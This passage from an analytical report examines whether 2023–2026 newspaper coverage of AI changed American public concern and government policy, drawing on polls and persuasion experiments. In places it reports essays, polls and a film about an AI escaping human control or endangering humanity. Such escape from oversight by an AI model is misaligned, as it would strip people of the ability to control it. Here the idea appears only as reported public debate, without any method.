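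Her charge of theft has had mixed results in court. In the 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books, the judge objected only to the pirated copies, so "theft" describes at most part of what the company did. She also predicted that when AI replaced work, employers rather than workers would collect the savings. The screenwriters' strike, which began six days before her essay appeared, showed that organized workers could sometimes prevent this.

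Her account is hard to combine with Ezra Klein's. He described developers driven by awe and dread, while she described companies using fine language to hide their pursuit of profit. Both kinds of people surely worked at the same companies, but the two accounts suggest different remedies. His supports slowing development, while hers supports laws on ownership, labour and competition, however fast the technology moves.

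### What newspapers said in their own name

Editorials were calmer than the famous guest essays. The Economist's leading article of 22 April 2023, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*, also cited the 2022 survey. It included the median risk estimate of 5 per cent and the quarter of researchers who saw no danger, so readers could see that experts disagreed. The article supported regulation mainly because of bias, privacy and copyright, and argued that governments should study the gravest risks and be ready to do more.

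The Guardian's editorials shifted their focus from the technology to its owners. In December 2022 one called ChatGPT "an eerily good human impersonator". In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within a week, and most of the board was replaced. The Guardian said in an editorial headline that the changes delivered "more for shareholders than for humanity". OpenAI had put a charity in control of its business to prevent that outcome. On the question of who should be in charge, The Guardian's position was now closer to Naomi Klein's than to Yudkowsky's.

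Many newspapers may not have had a view of their own in the first months. In the Spanish study, just 1.4 per cent of the opinions came from articles with no named writer, and González-Arias and López-García suspected that some papers were not ready to take a considered position. Readers had to rely on columnists and guest writers for one.

### Opinion pieces written with AI

Some guest writers now use a chatbot to write part of their essays. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran nearly 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged 0.1 per cent of the pieces from 2022, about its error rate, and 3.4 per cent of those from 2025. Most of the flagged pieces were only partly AI-written, and regular columnists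 wrote hardly any of them. Russell and colleagues say that writers almost never disclose the practice. They checked 200 flagged articles and found that 193 of the writers had disclosed nothing, but these were general news articles, not opinion pieces.

In August 2026 the news site Semafor used the same program on a month of guest columns in the three papers. The program labelled 10 of 310 columns as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). One writer, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, said he now wrote everything with AI for the same reason he used a calculator. The Journal's opinion editor defended him, saying the argument was his own. The Times forbids using AI to draft guest essays, but the program flagged 12 of them.

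## Whether the coverage changed what people thought

Americans grew more worried about AI in the same months that newspapers multiplied their coverage of it, which is the main reason to suspect that the coverage changed people's minds. But in those months millions of people also tried a chatbot for the first time, politicians began to talk about AI, and the technology improved quickly.

### The rise in concern

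The best record of the change comes from Pew Research Center (2023), which surveys large random samples of American adults. Pew briefly defines AI, then asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table also includes Pew's latest result, taken from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison of five surveys for the website Our World in Data.

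| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021, but its December 2022 and August 2023 surveys used identical wording, so a change in wording can't explain the 14-point rise between them. Chance can't explain it either, because more than 11,000 people answered the 2023 survey. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that the rise was "a notable shift in public opinion".

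Concern about AI had hardly changed by mid-December 2022, although DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and the engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient had all been in the news. ChatGPT had been public for about two weeks. Concern rose over the next seven and a half months, mostly among people who had felt equally concerned and excited. Their share fell by ten points, and the share who were mostly excited fell by five.

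Opinion moved in the same direction in a second series, where the share of adults who thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives fell from 48 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2023 (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2023).

AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that its compilers updated until January 2024, shows that other answers barely changed in spring 2023. The research group Rethink Priorities asked people in April and again in early June how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. The share who worried at least "a fair amount" rose only from 29 to 32 per cent, even though Hinton's warning and the extinction statement came between the two surveys. The polling company YouGov found that opinion of text-generating AI became slightly more favourable between January and May. The share who thought it was good for society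 rose from 13 to 19 per cent, while the share who thought it was bad fell from 36 to 34 per cent. Many Americans seem to have become more willing to choose "concerned" over "excited" without thinking about AI much more often.

AI also stayed low on the list of public worries, ranking 13th of the 16 issues Fox News asked voters about in 2023. Agenda-setting theory predicts that more coverage makes a subject seem more important. AI may have risen from an even lower rank, but it was still far behind the subjects that usually dominate the news.

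### A poll about the end of humanity

In the best-known poll of spring 2023, 61 per cent of Americans agreed that AI could put humanity's future at risk, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported the result on 17 May. The headline was stronger than the question because, according to the pollsters' summary, people had agreed that uncontrollable effects of AI "could be so harmful that it would risk humankind's future".

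The 61 per cent figure comes from one poll, so it can't show that opinion had changed. Monmouth University had asked a similar question earlier, and its results suggest that much of this worry predated the pause letter and Hinton's interview. In 2015, 44 per cent of Americans were worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and by January 2023 the figure was 55 per cent.

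People also answer very differently when a question lists AI alongside other dangers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and only 4 per cent chose AI. Someone can agree that AI might endanger humanity and still worry much more about nuclear war.

### Opinion in 2026

Public concern has outlasted the first wave of coverage. The monthly number of articles about generative AI had nearly halved by March 2025, but Pew's figure for public concern was still 50 per cent that June and 52 per cent a year later. Either people who became concerned in 2023 stayed concerned without many articles to remind them, or something other than the amount of coverage kept them worried.

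In all five surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended on how the question was worded. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good and 34 per cent expected the opposite. Pew and Gallup both offer a middle answer, which many people choose, and each found that only 9 per cent were positive.

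Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 how concerned people were that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", and 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. Because the question mentioned the threat, the total of 73 per cent doesn't show how many people would have thought of it unprompted.

Later that month the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. The interviews began about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but one poll can't show whether coverage of his resignation changed anyone's mind.

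### Explanations other than the newspapers

Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) divides people by how much they had heard or read about AI. Those who had heard the most were not the most worried, which suggests that simply hearing about AI did not make people worry.

| How much people had heard | Share of adults, Dec 2022 | Share of adults, Aug 2023 | More concerned, Dec 2022 | More concerned, Aug 2023 |
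|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 26% | 33% | 31% | 47% |
| A little | 59% | 56% | 39% | 58% |
| Nothing at all | 15% | 10% | about 46% | about 40% |

Pew didn't publish the two percentages in the bottom right of the table, but they can be estimated from the others. If concern within each awareness group had stayed at its December level, the growth in awareness would have left the national figure at about 37 per cent. The whole rise therefore came from people at the same level of awareness becoming more worried. What they heard may have changed, or something else may have affected them.

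Concern apparently didn't rise among people who had heard nothing about AI, as one would expect if news and conversation caused the increase. But the group is small, rounding alone could shift either estimate by ten points or more, and some of its members must have heard about AI and left the group by August. Pew's question also covers what people heard from television, friends or colleagues, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show that newspapers in particular caused the increase.

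Too few people had used chatbots in 2023 for their own experience to have been the main cause of the rise in concern. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) found that about one in six Americans had used a generative AI program by the spring. More than eight in ten of these users would have had to become mostly concerned to produce a 14-point rise on their own. Even if a quarter of adults had used one by August, more than half of them would have had to become mostly concerned.

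*Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew poll in which Americans viewed AI negatively while using it more than ever. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a similar pattern across countries in Gallup's polling, where people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. Yet *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. These comparisons don't show that using AI makes people afraid. Rich countries also differ from others in the jobs people could lose and the newspapers they read, and the North American papers that Piper and Pearman studied had a darker tone than those elsewhere.

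Politicians' statements probably explain some of the change in opinion since 2023. In the Reuters poll of May 2023, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's voters agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

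These are different questions, but the wording is unlikely to have reversed the order of the parties. General news coverage isn't a good explanation either, because supporters of both parties could see it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Trump, who was president by then, opposed slowing AI down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Many Republicans may have followed his lead, and many Democrats may have reacted against it. Partisan media could have had the same effect. None of this explains 2023 very well, because neither party had a settled position on AI then.

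Newspapers may also have responded to their readers, publishing more warnings because editors could see that worried people clicked on them. Pew's figures suggest that public concern didn't rise first, because it was still at its old level in December 2022 and coverage began to climb within weeks. After that, concern and coverage could have increased each other, and two surveys more than seven months apart can't show in what order this happened.

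### How researchers could separate the causes

To test whether coverage changed opinion, researchers would need to interview the same people every few weeks and record what they read, watched and used in between. If newspapers mattered, concern should rise sooner and more sharply among people who had just read about AI than among similar people who had used a chatbot or watched a politician's speech. Pew already surveys the same panel repeatedly, which is part of what such a study needs. But its published percentages describe the whole country and don't show who changed their minds or what they had been reading.

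A stronger test would be to choose at random who receives a newspaper. Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan did this in Virginia, in a study published in 2009. They sent some households The Washington Post, some the more conservative Washington Times and some neither. They found little evidence that the papers changed what people knew or thought about political events, although people who received either paper became more likely to support the Democratic candidate for governor. Many recipients may not have read the papers, which would hide an effect on those who did, but would also limit how much newspaper warnings could change opinion.

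Several British newspapers switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, which gave researchers a way to measure the papers' influence. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared readers of those papers with other people and found a large effect on voting. A similar study of AI coverage would need a newspaper that suddenly began to cover AI very differently from its rivals, and survey data on its readers from before and after the change.

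### What an op-ed does to its readers

Experiments can at least show whether reading an article can change someone's opinions. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five real op-eds that argued for libertarian positions, such as a flat income tax and private health insurance for veterans. None was about AI. The researchers recruited 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and randomly gave each person one op-ed or nothing to read. (The paper gives 3,567, which *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* corrects along with other small errors that don't affect the conclusions.) Everyone then answered the same questions on all five subjects.

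Readers moved towards the writer's position by 0.43 to 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. Their views on the other four subjects hardly changed. The researchers set the threshold for agreeing with the writer so that half of those who had read nothing counted as agreeing. By that measure, about 70 per cent of readers agreed.

Roughly half of the effect remained ten days later, and it had barely shrunk further after 30 days. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an article briefly brings certain considerations to mind and also gives readers information that lasts. The people they questioned again after a month didn't see the op-ed again, so they probably weren't only trying to please the researchers.

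The op-eds persuaded supporters of both parties, though they had a larger effect on Republicans than on Democrats. A second experiment tested four of the same op-eds on 2,181 people who follow policy for work, including journalists, congressional staff and academics. Each person read one op-ed or nothing, and the average effect was a little over half as large as in the first experiment.

Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato paid the participants, and its scholars wrote most of the op-eds. The researchers had an interest in finding that op-eds persuade readers, but they registered most of their analysis in advance and compared readers with a control group. A bigger problem is that people in an experiment read what they are given. At home they skip articles that look dull or disagreeable, and they may read an opposing piece the next morning.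 Coppock and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as a possible upper limit.

An essay about AI in early 2023 could have been at least as persuasive, because few readers had firm opinions and neither party had told its supporters what to think. The smallest effect in the first experiment came from an op-ed on climate change, a subject on which many Americans had already taken sides.

The finding that each op-ed changed opinion only on its own subject is evidence against op-eds having changed people's answers to Pew's question. Pew asked about AI in daily life, while Yudkowsky's essay was about superhuman machines and Naomi Klein's was about who profits from AI. Readers could have agreed entirely with either essay and still given Pew the same answer. Those who read several essays also met arguments that could have moved their opinions in different directions. Noam Chomsky and his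 co-writers argued that chatbots were much less intelligent than they seemed, while Yudkowsky warned of machines that would be too intelligent to control.

### Experiments with articles about AI

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for more attention to the danger of extinction, tested how real news items about AI affected people's views. It recruited 350 Americans online, divided them into seven groups of 50 and showed each group a different article or video. Before and after, it asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimate the chance of extinction and rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

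People gave more worried answers after every item. Yudkowsky's essay in Time raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction the most, by 11 percentage points. Another Time essay and a Fox News article raised it by about 4. Concern rose least after a Fox News video, by 0.7 points, and most after items from The Economist and CNN, by 1.5 points. On the question about three events, 52 per cent of those who read the Economist item gave AI more prominence afterwards, compared with about 30 per cent of those who saw either Fox item.

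These numbers are weak evidence of persuasion, because the Observatory describes no control group. It asked people what might wipe out humanity, showed them an article about AI wiping out humanity, and asked again. Many participants must have guessed which answer the Observatory hoped for, a problem researchers call a demand effect. Others may have named AI the second time only because they had just read about it. The Observatory didn't question them again later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

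The Observatory concluded that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, and fewer than two-thirds trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in length, argument and the people they quoted. To test the effect of trust, the researchers needed to show the same article under different outlets' names. With 50 people per item, the margin of error on a figure such as 48 per cent is about 14 points, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

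The first set of answers is more useful than the change in answers, because people gave the first set before they had read anything. In those first answers, the share naming AI as a possible cause of extinction rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023. That is an increase of 78 per cent, not 178 per cent as the Observatory says. The increase is consistent with the news having made the danger more familiar, but doesn't prove it, because people who take surveys online probably also tried ChatGPT earlier than most.

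Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had a control group, so they are better evidence that extinction headlines can make AI seem more dangerous. But they, too, measured the effect right after people read the headlines.

Polls on the six-month pause provide some evidence about framing. According to AI Impacts, 69 per cent of people supported a pause when YouGov first asked in April 2023, after giving them a message in favour of one. About a week later, 58 per cent supported it in response to a modified question. When Rethink Priorities gave people arguments on both sides, support was 51 per cent. The 18-point gap between the first and last of these results may not be due to hearing only one side, because the polls used different samples and wording. YouGov also tried three versions of its question, and support stayed between 58 and 61 per cent, even when the question included a short statement of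 the case against a pause. YouGov found similar support in April, June and August, so months of coverage did little to change public support for a pause.

### From one essay to the national figure

Coppock and colleagues estimate that even the most widely read op-ed reaches about 0.2 per cent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers changed their minds, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points.

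| What people read | Adults reached | Share of them who change their minds | National change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very successful essay | 0.2% | 10% | 0.02 points |
| Ten such essays with no readers in common | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| One essay that every adult reads | 100% | 10% | 10 points |
| News of any kind about AI | 89% | 16% | 14 points |

The 14-point rise in Pew's figure was 700 times the effect of one successful essay. Even if every adult in the country had read such an essay and a tenth had permanently changed their minds, the figure would have risen by only 10 points. The famous essays of 2023 therefore can't have caused the rise directly.

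News as a whole is a more plausible cause. By August 2023, 89 per cent of adults had heard or read at least a little about AI. If news was the only cause, it must have made a net 16 per cent or so of them mostly concerned. In Coppock and colleagues' experiment, an op-ed won over about 20 per cent of its readers at first, and perhaps half of that effect lasted a month. So the news would have needed a larger lasting effect than an op-ed that people read to the end. A single news report surely doesn't have one, but many people came across the subject dozens of times in those months, and nobody has measured the effect of that repeated exposure.

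Essays could also have influenced people indirectly, which this calculation leaves out. Many people who never read Kevin Roose's column heard about his conversation with Bing's chatbot because other newspapers, television programmes and websites repeated the story.

### Whether newspapers influenced policy

An essay can matter without changing national opinion if the right few hundred people read it. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that lawmakers share op-eds during debates to persuade other lawmakers, and their second experiment suggests that such readers sometimes change their minds. In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI on behalf of a think tank. Emails that told a story engaged the legislators at least as well as emails that offered expert information. They measured engagement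 by actions such as following a link, so the experiment doesn't show that either kind of email changed a law.

The evidence on the main decisions of 2023 is mostly dates and officials' statements. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured regulation. The hearing came seven weeks after the pause letter and 15 days after Hinton's interview. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, gave a different reason for acting, saying that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake. He opened the hearing by playing a recorded imitation of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written.

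The Reuters poll appeared the day after the hearing, so it can't have prompted the hearing, but campaigners used it at once. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, told Reuters that the institute had "the benefit of public perception" in calling for action. The poll doesn't show whether the letter's publicity had helped to produce that perception. If it had, the institute was citing the result of its own campaign as a reason for lawmakers to act.

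President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had been impressed and alarmed by what he had seen of AI, including fake pictures of himself and his dog, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said Biden had also found more to worry about after watching a Mission: Impossible film whose villain is an AI that has escaped control. Reed gave the demonstrations and the film more credit than any newspaper, though he was telling reporters an appealing story and left out the staff who wrote the order.

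Some of the order's contents also predate the coverage. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt with discrimination and privacy, eight weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Newspapers can't have put those subjects on the White House's agenda in 2023, although they may have helped turn the blueprint's advice into an order. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The clearest official reference to press coverage came from the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. After the extinction statement of 30 May, he said, "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses existential risks," and assured them that the government was looking at the matter carefully. On 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park in November. Sunak's remarks that week were plainly a response to reports of the statement, but the reports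 are less likely to have given him the idea of treating extinction as a matter for government. He had already discussed threats to humanity's existence with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May.

An essay in the Financial Times may have had a more direct effect. In the long piece, published on 13 April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth argued that governments must slow down the race to build what he called "God-like AI". In June the British government chose him to lead its new £100 million AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. But ministers had other reasons to pick him, since he had invested in dozens of AI companies and co-written a well-known annual report on the field.

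Officials can use newspapers to promote decisions they have already made, so coverage and policy may appear together even when neither reporters nor readers influenced the outcome. Lina Khan, a regulator, had been worried about large technology companies for years before The New York Times published her guest essay in May 2023. To show that an article changed a policy, researchers would need evidence such as a draft officials rewrote after reading it, or a memo that cites it as a reason. Yudkowsky's essay came up in the White House briefing room, but no American or British measure of 2023 resembled the worldwide shutdown he had asked for.
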